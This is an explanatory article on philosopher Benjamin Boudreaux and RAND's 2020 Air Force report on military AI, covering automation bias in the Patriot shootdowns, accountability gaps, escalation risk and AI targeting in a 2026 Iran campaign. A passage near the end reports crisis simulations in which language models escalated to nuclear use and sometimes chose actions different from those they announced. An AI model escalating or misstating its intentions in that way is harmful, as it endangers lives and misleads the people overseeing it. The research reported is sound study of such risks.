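# Benjamin Boudreaux on AI in National Security Decisions and Human Judgment

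## Who is Benjamin Boudreaux, and what has he written about AI in national security?

Benjamin Boudreaux is a philosopher and former US diplomat who studies the ethics of artificial intelligence at RAND, a non-profit research institute best known for its work for the US Defense Department. Some of his research is about AI that advises or acts for military and national security decision-makers. Such software may help a commander find a target or choose a response in a crisis. It may also be wrong, and the commander may believe it anyway or have too little time to check it. Boudreaux and his co-authors have asked who is responsible in such cases, whether faster decisions could widen a war, and how much of a decision to use force a human must make.

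Boudreaux holds a doctorate in philosophy from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's degree in foreign service from Georgetown, according to Poynter's short biography, *Benjamin Boudreaux*. Before joining RAND, he worked in the State Department's cyber policy office on security, stability and human rights in cyberspace. He has taught ethics and government to prisoners at San Quentin, and he now teaches ethics at RAND's graduate school.

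Boudreaux has written on subjects beyond AI and war. He and six others wrote a 2022 report on ranking cybersecurity risks to US elections, according to the RAND staff page of a colleague, *Elizabeth Bodine-Baron*. Another colleague's RAND page, *Anton Shenk*, lists a 2025 paper he wrote with four others on possible routes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He has produced less on military AI: one long co-authored report, some remarks to the press, and an essay, excerpted by Giving Compass, on the fear that American scruples about AI give less scrupulous rivals an advantage. In 2026 he added a mathematical model of how people lose control over collective decisions, which covers military uses as one of several cases.

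### The report for the Air Force

The US Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources commissioned *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) from Project AIR FORCE, the RAND division that serves as the Air Force's research centre. Forrest Morgan is the study's first author and Boudreaux the second; the other five are Andrew Lohn, Mark Ashby, Christian Curriden, Kelly Klima and Derek Grossman. They asked which military uses of AI would arrive within 10 to 15 years, what legal and moral problems these would bring, and what China and Russia were building. They also examined whether the United States, China or Russia had ethical limits that an opponent could exploit, and how the Air Force could gain the benefits of AI while containing the risks.

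The team did the research between October 2017 and September 2018 and delivered the report in October 2018. It became public only after it was cleared for release in March 2020. By then the authors considered it out of date, and they warned in the preface that it "does not capture the current state of the topic". It is more dated now. In 2018 they could still write that computers had yet to reach human level in language-heavy tasks, and that using game-playing AI for military strategy was a distant hope. Their accounts of Chinese and Russian programmes are also out of date. The conceptual chapters have lasted better, because a commander who cannot check the reasons behind a recommendation has the same problem whichever program made it.

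The team read the technical and legal literature, including Chinese and Russian publications, and surveyed public opinion in the United States. They also consulted classified sources to avoid errors about foreign programmes, but included nothing classified in the report. They interviewed 29 experts, among them AI researchers, former Defense Department officials, retired generals, and specialists on China and Russia.

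The researchers interviewed 24 people using a set list of questions. They also spoke informally with five others when they were available, but left them out of the statistics. Of the 24, 17 had expertise in AI, five in China and four in Russia, with two people in more than one group. Twenty-three were men. Each session lasted at most an hour and the interviewers let people talk, so not everyone was asked every question, though the charts of the results are labeled "N = 24".

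Two researchers coded the answers separately, and the team then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who give one answer also tend to give the others. Alpha was 0.75 for the benefits of military AI and 0.13 for the risks. The experts named benefits more or less interchangeably, while their fears fell into clusters: vulnerability and dangerous errors, a greater risk of war, and overconfidence in the machine's results. Together these clusters accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in the answers about risk. Twenty-four people is a small sample for this sort of analysis, and the team counted only what each person happened to mention. The clusters suggest how specialists group the dangers, but they don't show how likely those dangers are.

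### A compound, a commander and a recommendation

In the second half of each interview, the team presented two or three invented scenarios from a set of ten. In one, an AI system analyses population data, geography, drone video and other sources, and reports with very high confidence that several high-value targets are in a compound. It also reports to the commander that the compound is strongly defended, so a ground assault would cause many casualties in the special operations team and possibly among civilians nearby. The system recommends a strike with an armed autonomous system.

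The software in this story is a decision support system, which analyses data or recommends actions to a person who makes the formal decision. Morgan and colleagues list real programmes beside the scenario, including Project Maven, a Pentagon effort launched in 2017 to process drone video with computer vision.

Such software is an example of autonomy at rest, which informs human decisions without acting physically. In autonomy in motion, a machine acts physically. The best-known example is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human authorising each attack. Public alarm had focused on these weapons, but Morgan and colleagues think software that only informs decisions may not be safer, because of how armies pass information upward. Suppose an analyst relies on the software to pick out the compound and sends the finding to a superior, who sends it on. The commander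 at the top may not know that a machine was involved. Senior leaders would want human judgment in a decision like this and might believe they were getting it. Morgan and colleagues call this outcome "humans-in-motion", because the software stays at rest while people carry out the killing.

Other terms describe a person's role relative to the "loop", the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the Air Force colonel John Boyd made central to Western military doctrine. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, and on the loop if the machine can act alone while a person supervises and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop and the weapon is fully autonomous. The commander who orders the strike on the compound is in the loop for that order. After launch, the armed system's behaviour depends on its own settings, which may differ very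 little in their engineering. On warships with the Aegis missile defence system, an operator can switch from approving engagements to supervising automatic fire by pushing a button. If events move too fast for the supervisor to intervene, a weapon with a human on the loop is fully autonomous in practice.

The strike also has to satisfy the law of armed conflict, the international rules on the conduct of war. Under the principle of distinction, the commander may attack only military objectives, so the system needs to have identified the people in the compound correctly. Proportionality prohibits the attack if the harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the military objective. Precaution requires the commander to take steps to spare civilians. Long before any battle, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review new weapons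 for legality. The United States has not joined the protocol but has a long-standing policy of doing such reviews.

Morgan and colleagues divide the risks of AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks. Ethical risks include breaches of the law of armed conflict, harm for which nobody is accountable, violations of human dignity, and threats to privacy and human rights. Operational risks arise when a system does not work as its users intend. Users may trust it too much or too little, an enemy may hack it or corrupt its training data, or several complex systems may interact and cause an accident that no one predicted. Strategic risks affect national aims. Leaders may use force more readily if they do not have to risk their own soldiers, a conflict may escalate, and cheap tools may reach terrorists. AI might also locate an opponent's nuclear launchers, which could tempt one side to strike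 first.

The categories are a convenience, as the authors admit. Many risks fit more than one, and the line between ethical and operational risks depends partly on the reader's moral theory. In a case like the compound, one bad recommendation could involve all three categories, since overtrust is classed under operations, accountability under ethics and escalation under strategy.

### Whose views are these?

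The report's table of contents lists no chapter authors, so it is easy to credit Boudreaux with claims he only helped to relay. As a philosopher, he is the obvious candidate to have written the chapter on risk, but this is a guess.

The chapter also reports mostly other people's fears. The team drew its list of risks from the literature and the interviews, and the chapter opens with earlier warnings. Almost 4,000 researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. A reported 4,000 Google employees had objected to their company's work on Project Maven. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty, the Holy See had called it immoral to use a weapon whose behaviour people cannot completely control, and governments were debating the issue at the United Nations.

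The paper presents both sides of the dispute over whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law of armed conflict at all. Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, had argued that they cannot. It said a machine cannot read the body language that separates a frightened civilian from an enemy about to attack, least of all in a city where fighters wear no uniform. Nor can a machine judge proportionality, which requires weighing unlike values and not only comparing quantities. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt and others answered that these objections rule out certain uses and designs, but not autonomous weapons as a whole. A weapon used on the open ocean or against an isolated military target might never face these hard judgments, and the weapons might also improve.

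After laying this out, the authors write that this is "not the place to arbitrate this debate". They say much the same about whether a machine that kills a person violates human dignity. They also report the US government's claim that more autonomy can serve humanitarian ends, but add in a footnote that they do not definitively evaluate it. The chapter is therefore weak evidence of what Boudreaux, or even the team, believed about these arguments, though it is good evidence of which ones were circulating in 2018.

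The authors take their own positions in the findings and recommendations. They judge the risks to be most serious when systems perform critical functions without human direction or oversight. They also advise the Air Force to keep developing military AI, because staying out of the competition would leave it to others. This is the joint advice of seven people to a military sponsor, and it should be quoted as such.

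The press is a better source for Boudreaux's own views. In late 2023 the journalist Sarah Scoles quoted him in Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. The Defense Department had just asked for $1.8 billion for AI and machine learning in 2024, and another $1.4 billion for a programme to link sensors, vehicles and people around the world. Boudreaux said the United States had declared an interest in using AI across "all warfighting functions". He also called current systems "brittle and unreliable" and said their effects in complex surroundings could not always be predicted well. Some of the experts in the earlier interviews had worried about brittleness under attack, but here Boudreaux was giving his own view of the systems of 2023.

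He was fairly hopeful about the ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020, which require personnel to understand how AI systems work and be able to switch them off. He thought the principles would reduce a good deal of the risk if carried out successfully, though much depended on the details. He also pointed to the pressure on the United States not to be more restrictive than its adversaries. The article's description of a "land grab" for military AI projects comes from Sean Smith, chief engineer at BlueHalo, a contractor that sells such systems.

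### From weapons to human agency

In the 2020 report, Morgan and colleagues kept to the near term and expressly set aside the long-term, possibly existential dangers that some people expect from artificial general intelligence. But they warned that an arms race could eventually threaten people's ability to exercise agency over military AI. Boudreaux has since extended this concern to AI in general. Human agency here means people's capacity to set aims and shape outcomes, alone or together.

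He gave his reasons in RAND's June 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* He said agency matters because people need it to pursue anything else they value, and that they might lose it without any dramatic moment. Each decision to hand a task to AI could be sensible, but together these decisions could leave people choosing only among options that AI had already shaped. The commander who does not know where the target list came from is in a similar position.

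The interview draws on a formal model that Boudreaux built with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) names military applications, democratic governance and critical infrastructure as high-stakes fields in which policymakers should consider a minimum level of human participation.

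## Why might commanders trust an AI adviser too much, and who answers for the mistake?

The commander in the compound scenario could ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one. Morgan and colleagues treat both errors as failures of trust.

Many AI systems, especially those built on deep neural networks, reach their results in ways that people cannot easily trace, which can lead people to trust them too little. An operator who can't see why the software picked out the compound may ignore it or misuse it. Testing often fails to settle the doubt, because a laboratory or a closed range may not resemble the place where the system will work. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that engineers had not yet built software that could show people what it had learned. He thought the military needed to test such systems "intellectually" as well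 as physically before it could have much confidence in them.

Commanders trust AI too much out of habit and haste. Morgan and colleagues expected the problem to grow as armed forces used AI more regularly, which they now do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that US commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, named after Project Maven, for targeting information in the war against Iran. Better software does not necessarily solve the problem, because people have little reason to check a system they have seen get it right many times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from overtrust when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

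### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias means accepting a computer's answer while ignoring, or not looking for, evidence against it. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because no alarm has sounded. Morgan and colleagues illustrate it with the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired on 11 targets. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died.

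The Tornado was shot down first, in March. Its transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it seemed to the aircrew to be working. Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. In its summary of the inquiry, the UK Ministry of Defence blamed this partly on classification criteria that were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The rules of engagement let the Patriot crew fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

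This fits the definition of automation bias well, because the crew acted on the computer's answer before the contrary evidence came in. But if the missile had been real, waiting for that evidence could have killed them. Ivor Caplin, a junior British defence minister, told Parliament in 2004 that no single cause was to blame.

The loss of the Navy jet is a less clear example. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that after the Tornado's loss, units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries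 to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order allowed the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor, searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist, hit the F/A-18.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. They did trust the machine, but the tactical director also either did not know or had forgotten what his order would do, which is more a matter of confusion about the machine's settings than of overconfidence in its output.

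Human oversight did not prevent the mistake in either case, and sources disagree about whether the operators were in or on the loop. Morgan and colleagues put them on the loop. Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), writes in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that humans were in the loop both times. Patriot allows either arrangement. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley's account of the Navy jet supports Morgan and colleagues, though a human order did release the missile. The British account of a crew with a minute to decide sounds more like a human in the loop.

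### Who taught the crews to trust it?

Morgan and colleagues write that a major factor was operators "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". They took the phrase from Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how the Army had fitted people and machine together. Hawley, however, used it to describe Patriot's organisational culture. The operators had largely done what the Army trained them to do, and he warned against blaming them too much.

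Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified targets, but developers did not fully fix the fault, and crews did not learn about it in training. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army grew more confident in the system. The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines, but gave them little practice at judging confusing cases. Hawley had warned of such trouble in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the invasion, one of the Army's investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

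The shootdowns then led to the opposite error, too little trust. The Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, though luckily Iraq fired no more of them. Scharre considers this loss of trust even more catastrophic than the shootdowns.

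### Does military training reduce the bias?

Kahn and colleagues ran what they call the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 cadets they had invited at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. The researchers limited the public sample to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

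Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it.

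| Outcome, as a share of the trials analysed | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These shares include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice. When the researchers analysed only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between participants, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

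The cadets seem to have been more careful, but the study can't show that West Point made them so. They were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. The difference in caution remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But once they accounted for whether a person was a cadet or a member of the public, that person's background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, did not predict whether they would follow bad advice. This counts against the idea that AI education explains the result. Public exposure to AI also changed greatly in the three years between the surveys, though Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still holds.

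Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The cadets were less prone to overtrust than the other group, but there was no measurable difference in undertrust. A military that trains its officers only to doubt AI may lose much of its benefit.

The Patriot crews had military training too, and it taught them to trust the system, so what an army teaches matters at least as much as whether it trains people at all. After 2003 the Army began showing Patriot trainees cases like the two shootdowns and teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought this was an improvement but not enough, because courses were not much longer and soldiers still moved on before they were fully proficient. In tests that departed from the script, crews still made similar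 mistakes. Good training also cannot make up for every design fault. The way a system presents information contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

People may also lose the skills they need to check the machine. Hawley points to pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls and become worse at flying by hand. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become less able to do it themselves. It also quotes the French admiral Pierre Vandier, who said that people who use AI more will use their brains "in a different way", though this is a commander's impression and not a measure of lost skill. Emelia Probasco of CSET discussed AI's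 effect on military judgment in a Foreign Affairs essay that August, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military*. Kahn and colleagues tested each person once, so their experiment cannot show whether judgment gets worse over years of use.

### The accountability gap

Suppose the commander orders the strike on the compound and the people inside turn out to be civilians. Morgan and colleagues give three reasons why it matters that someone answers for this. The threat of punishment deters people from causing harm. Legal responsibility makes it a particular person's job to ensure that an attack is lawful. Moral responsibility determines who ought to feel guilt or shame and who owes the victims redress.

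Critics argue that autonomous weapons leave nobody to fill these roles. It makes little sense to punish a machine or expect it to make amends. Because the machine chose the particular target, the commander seems less responsible. The developer, programmer and tester had no part in choosing when or where to use the weapon. The law of armed conflict also does not provide the civil claims for negligence that might otherwise apply. If each of these people has a good excuse, there is an accountability gap, meaning that no person can properly be held responsible for a harmful act.

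Defenders reply that the law already identifies the responsible person. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* places legal duties such as proportionality on the people who use weapons, and the duty to take precautions may grow as the weapon does more by itself. On this view, a commander who chooses to use the machine is responsible even when the machine chooses the target.

Critics answer that it is often unclear who the "user" is. It could be the officer who ordered the mission, the operator who switched the weapon on, or the planner who set its limits, and each can blame another. Complex systems can also fail in ways that none of these people could reasonably have foreseen, in which case the critics think that even a user who can be identified may not be at fault.

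Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects military organisations to solve the first problem by writing rules. They already assign responsibility when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes, and she thinks they will do the same for autonomous systems. She also notes that responsibility does not always require direct control. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer handles it more safely, yet they remain responsible for the aircraft. Such rules can settle who must answer for an accident, but they are less help in deciding whether that person deserves the blame.

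Elke Schwarz objects to treating the problem mainly as one of compliance. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Schwarz regards responsibility in war as a human matter and would first ask whether present choices are leading to a more violent future.

### When someone signs but has not judged

The critics made their argument about autonomous weapons, and at first it seems not to apply to decision support systems, because a named commander approves the strike on the compound. A human being applies the law, and a court or a superior officer knows whom to question.

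But the commander may have approved the strike without really judging it, either because the software gave no reasons that anyone could check or because the commander did not know a machine was involved. The software may also have filtered out the alternatives before the commander saw them. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a defence website, calls this filtering the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, because a commander cannot give the wrong weight to options that never appear. Morgan and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how a human in the loop reduces the risk when the system only gives advice.

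In these cases somebody is formally accountable, but meeting one of the three purposes of accountability does not guarantee meeting the others. The legal purpose is the easiest to meet, since the commander has a duty to make sure the strike is lawful. Punishment will deter others only if they have a practical way to notice such errors. Moral blame depends on what the commander knew and could have checked. A commander who ignored a warning is much more to blame than one who received the same confident report as everyone else.

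In the Navy jet case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after the missile's launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. The director had given the order, but others had designed the automatic mode, set the training and encouraged crews to trust the system. They could also be held responsible, and the danger was that the director would take the blame for all of them.

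The commander could still be at fault for relying on advice that nobody could check, since the law requires precautions before an attack. So could the senior officers who bought the system and wrote the procedures. If following those procedures means trusting an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, Kahn and colleagues point out that the error is the organisation's rather than a case of individual automation bias. An inquiry into the compound strike would therefore need to look well beyond the commander's decision, to records of what the software recommended, what it left out, and who decided that this was enough.

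### What the public accepted

Morgan and colleagues also asked about 2,500 Americans which military uses of AI they thought were ethically permissible. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey had 26 questions on subjects ranging from drone swarms and robots at checkpoints to fake videos of foreign leaders, plus nine about the respondents themselves. The team compared the respondents' demographics with the country's, but people who sign up for paid online tasks are not a random sample of Americans.

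Respondents were most comfortable with software that helps a human decide. About 87 per cent accepted a program that analyses data to locate enemy targets, but only 58 per cent accepted one that advises a commander on how to attack them. Almost 70 per cent rejected missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation, though opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when the question described a losing battle.

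Fifty-seven per cent of respondents agreed that autonomous weapons are impermissible because they cannot be held accountable or punished for wrongful actions. This shows that many people share this concern, but the question is awkward because someone might agree that nobody can punish a weapon and still think its use permissible, or oppose such weapons for another reason. It is also about punishing the weapon, whereas the accountability gap concerns whether any person can answer for what the weapon does.

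The survey cannot support Morgan and colleagues' suggestion that the 87 per cent may itself reflect automation bias. A person can think it permissible for the military to use target-finding software while expecting an analyst to check every result, and may even find it acceptable for that reason. Kahn and colleagues' aircraft exercise is a far better measure of the bias because it gave participants computer output to check, which the survey did not. Approval also fell from 87 per cent for software that finds targets to 58 per cent for software that recommends how to attack them, which suggests that many respondents were not simply deferring to computers.

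## Do faster decisions raise the risk of war?

When Morgan and colleagues asked experts how armed forces could benefit from AI, the experts most often named speed. They often explained this benefit with Boyd's loop. In combat, observing and orienting mean detecting and identifying a target, while deciding and acting mean choosing to attack it and carrying out the attack. A force that completes the loop faster than its enemy can strike before the enemy can defend itself or plan its own attack.

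Morgan and colleagues add two caveats. In an operation, deciding often takes less time than moving people and equipment or waiting for missiles to reach their targets. More time can also be an advantage. In a standoff, a government may hope that its opponent will back down or offer to negotiate, which is less likely if the opponent has to respond at once.

Two made-up examples show how much the first caveat matters. Suppose an air operation takes 14 hours, including two hours for commanders to decide what to do. If AI cuts the decision time by 90 per cent, it saves 108 minutes, or about 13 per cent of the operation. Even an instant decision would save only a seventh. Now suppose a missile defence crew takes 30 seconds to respond to an attack, including 20 seconds to decide. The same percentage cut saves 18 seconds, or 60 per cent of the response time. The proportion of total time saved is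 the decision's share of that time multiplied by the percentage cut in decision time, so AI helps most where deciding takes up most of the time.

### From approving to supervising

The air commanders still have 12 minutes, enough to look at the main evidence and perhaps refuse, but the missile crew has two seconds, which is too short for anyone to check a radar track. To gain the 18 seconds, the crew has to stop approving each shot and let the system fire by itself. This moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they can still intervene but may be too slow to do so.

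Morgan and colleagues accept some of this shift. They want a human operator to authorise each use of lethal force in most cases, but they also want some weapons that can operate under supervision or with full autonomy when the tactical situation requires it. They say every system should have an override so that commanders can step in. An override makes sense for a drone that searches an area for hours, but it does little for a crew with two seconds to act. They also warn that changing a weapon's mode can make the whole system unsafe unless engineers designed the controls for it from the start.

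### Speed in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI on a large scale to find targets. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System, which used Anthropic's language model Claude, combined intelligence from many sources and ranked the targets. According to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

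Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. An Air Force general credited it with getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. The second case resembles the missile defence example, because a pilot in danger needs a warning immediately. But a warning doesn't commit anyone to an attack, so the pilot gains time and still makes the decision.

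Targeting is different. A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Reviewers may have had longer for each, since many people can work at once and planners could have chosen some targets before the war. But O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, considered the time for review "exceedingly small" and expected it to lead to mistakes.

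On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to the press, and reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, so it is still unclear how much AI or haste contributed. O'Connor compares the strike with an attack in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed that attack on a mistake by an overwhelmed crew, who were not using AI.

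Fast targeting did not end the war either. Cooper said his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, but Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the war began. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. Morgan and colleagues' first caveat seems to apply to whole wars as well as single operations, since a shortage of targets was not what kept the United States from reaching a settlement.

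### How a conflict could start or spread

Speed aside, a government that can send machines in place of soldiers risks fewer of its own people and may choose force where it would otherwise have negotiated. Morgan and colleagues take this argument from critics such as Human Rights Watch, who add that civilians would bear more of the harm. More frequent use of force would also create more chances for a small conflict to grow. On the Iran war, O'Connor writes that the US administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems, but this doesn't show that President Trump would have held back without them.

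Speed matters more in a "flash war", a term that comes from the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and the Dow Jones share index dropped sharply within minutes. In a flash war, one side's system might respond automatically to a suspicious movement. The other side's system would treat the response as an attack and fire back, and the fighting could spread before diplomats had time to talk. The danger comes from how the systems interact, even if neither is faulty, so engineers who tested each one alone might never find it.

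The comparison with the stock market is limited because computers can trade far faster than ships and aircraft can move. A flash war is most plausible in cyberspace or where opposing weapons are already close together. The campaign in Iran provides little evidence about this risk, since accounts of it describe people ordering strikes with the help of AI rather than two automated forces reacting to each other.

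Armies could also escalate by copying each other. Morgan and colleagues asked two versions of a survey question about a losing battle, one in which the enemy was using autonomous weapons and one in which it was not. Respondents were substantially more willing to accept such weapons if the enemy was already using them.

This suggests that some people's objections depend on what the other side does. If people in rival countries feel the same way, the first army to use autonomous weapons would weaken public resistance to them on both sides. But the survey covered only Americans, and people answering a hypothetical question may feel differently during a real war. Governments also don't always do what the public would allow. Morgan and colleagues go too far when they take the results to suggest that the public "understands the need to match enemy escalation to avoid defeat", because the questions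 were about what is permissible, and respondents might think a weapon permissible but unwise.

Survey respondents also knew whether the enemy was using autonomous weapons, but a commander may not, because an autonomous weapon can look from outside just like one that a person controls. Morgan and colleagues point out that the use of chemical weapons is hard to prove even though they leave physical evidence, and autonomy might leave very little. An army could therefore give up its own restraint because it wrongly suspected that the enemy had done so.

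### Would AI make nuclear war more likely?

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, weapons that could survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker in return. Submarines and mobile launchers could survive because they are hard to find. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2018 RAND paper by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, a member of their team, which considered whether AI might eventually locate all of an opponent's launchers. A side with this ability could attack without fear of retaliation. The other side would have a reason to fire its missiles before losing them, even if it only believed they were vulnerable.

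*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives reasons to doubt that such an attack would work. The attacker has to send a mobile launcher's position to a weapon, and the launcher can drive away before the weapon arrives. The attacker would also need to hit every launcher at about the same time. Tracking submarines would take better batteries and a vast number of sensors, and underwater communication is difficult. Better AI alone would not solve these problems, but a government that feared such an attack might act before knowing whether it would work.

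The article mainly argues that AI's effect depends on how secure states already feel. A government confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear systems, but one that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war has more reason to do so. A fearful government might let commanders launch without further orders, or adopt "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. Fast conventional wars could increase this fear, because leaders might expect defeat before they had time to think. The article suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than countries with safer forces.

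Speed could also reduce the danger. If AI recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to question the warning. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be an error. That time would not help an officer who had learned to accept whatever the computer reported. The article acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the question, so its argument about second-strike forces is a prediction.

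*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, from the same journal, also argues that judging the risks of AI in nuclear command requires considering a country's forces and plans. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning of an attack. A false alarm could then start a war. A country without such missiles would have less need to hurry, whatever software it used.

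But the article also describes a danger that secure submarines might not prevent. In a conventional war, an AI system authorized to attack satellites could disable some that serve both the enemy's conventional and nuclear forces. The enemy might see this as a strategic threat, even if neither side had put AI in its nuclear command system.

### What crisis simulations show

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

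Twelve of the games had deadlines. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines limited the number of turns and not the time for thinking, so a losing model faced a last chance to avoid defeat rather than pressure to decide quickly. That makes the result weaker evidence that time pressure is dangerous. The deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The sample is small too, since GPT-5.2 played its rivals only four times without a deadline and eight times with one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 typically escalated to about the same high level with or without a deadline.

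Payne's results on accidents are more relevant to unintended war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Payne built the accidents into the game, so the results don't show how common such errors would be, only that one error near the top of the escalation scale can be enough to cause all-out nuclear war. No model ever made a concession, and nuclear moves led opponents to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

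Other tests had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do in a crisis. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Differences in test design probably explain much of the gap between these results and Payne's. Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while Jensen and colleagues' models answered one question at a time, with no opponent.

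The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the prompts. A commander who asked only once might not realise that asking again could produce a different recommendation.

Neither experiment included human players, so neither can show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts. But a model's advice to escalate leads to escalation only if someone follows it, and none of these results measure how often officers would. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

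### The race to the bottom and the "ethics gap"

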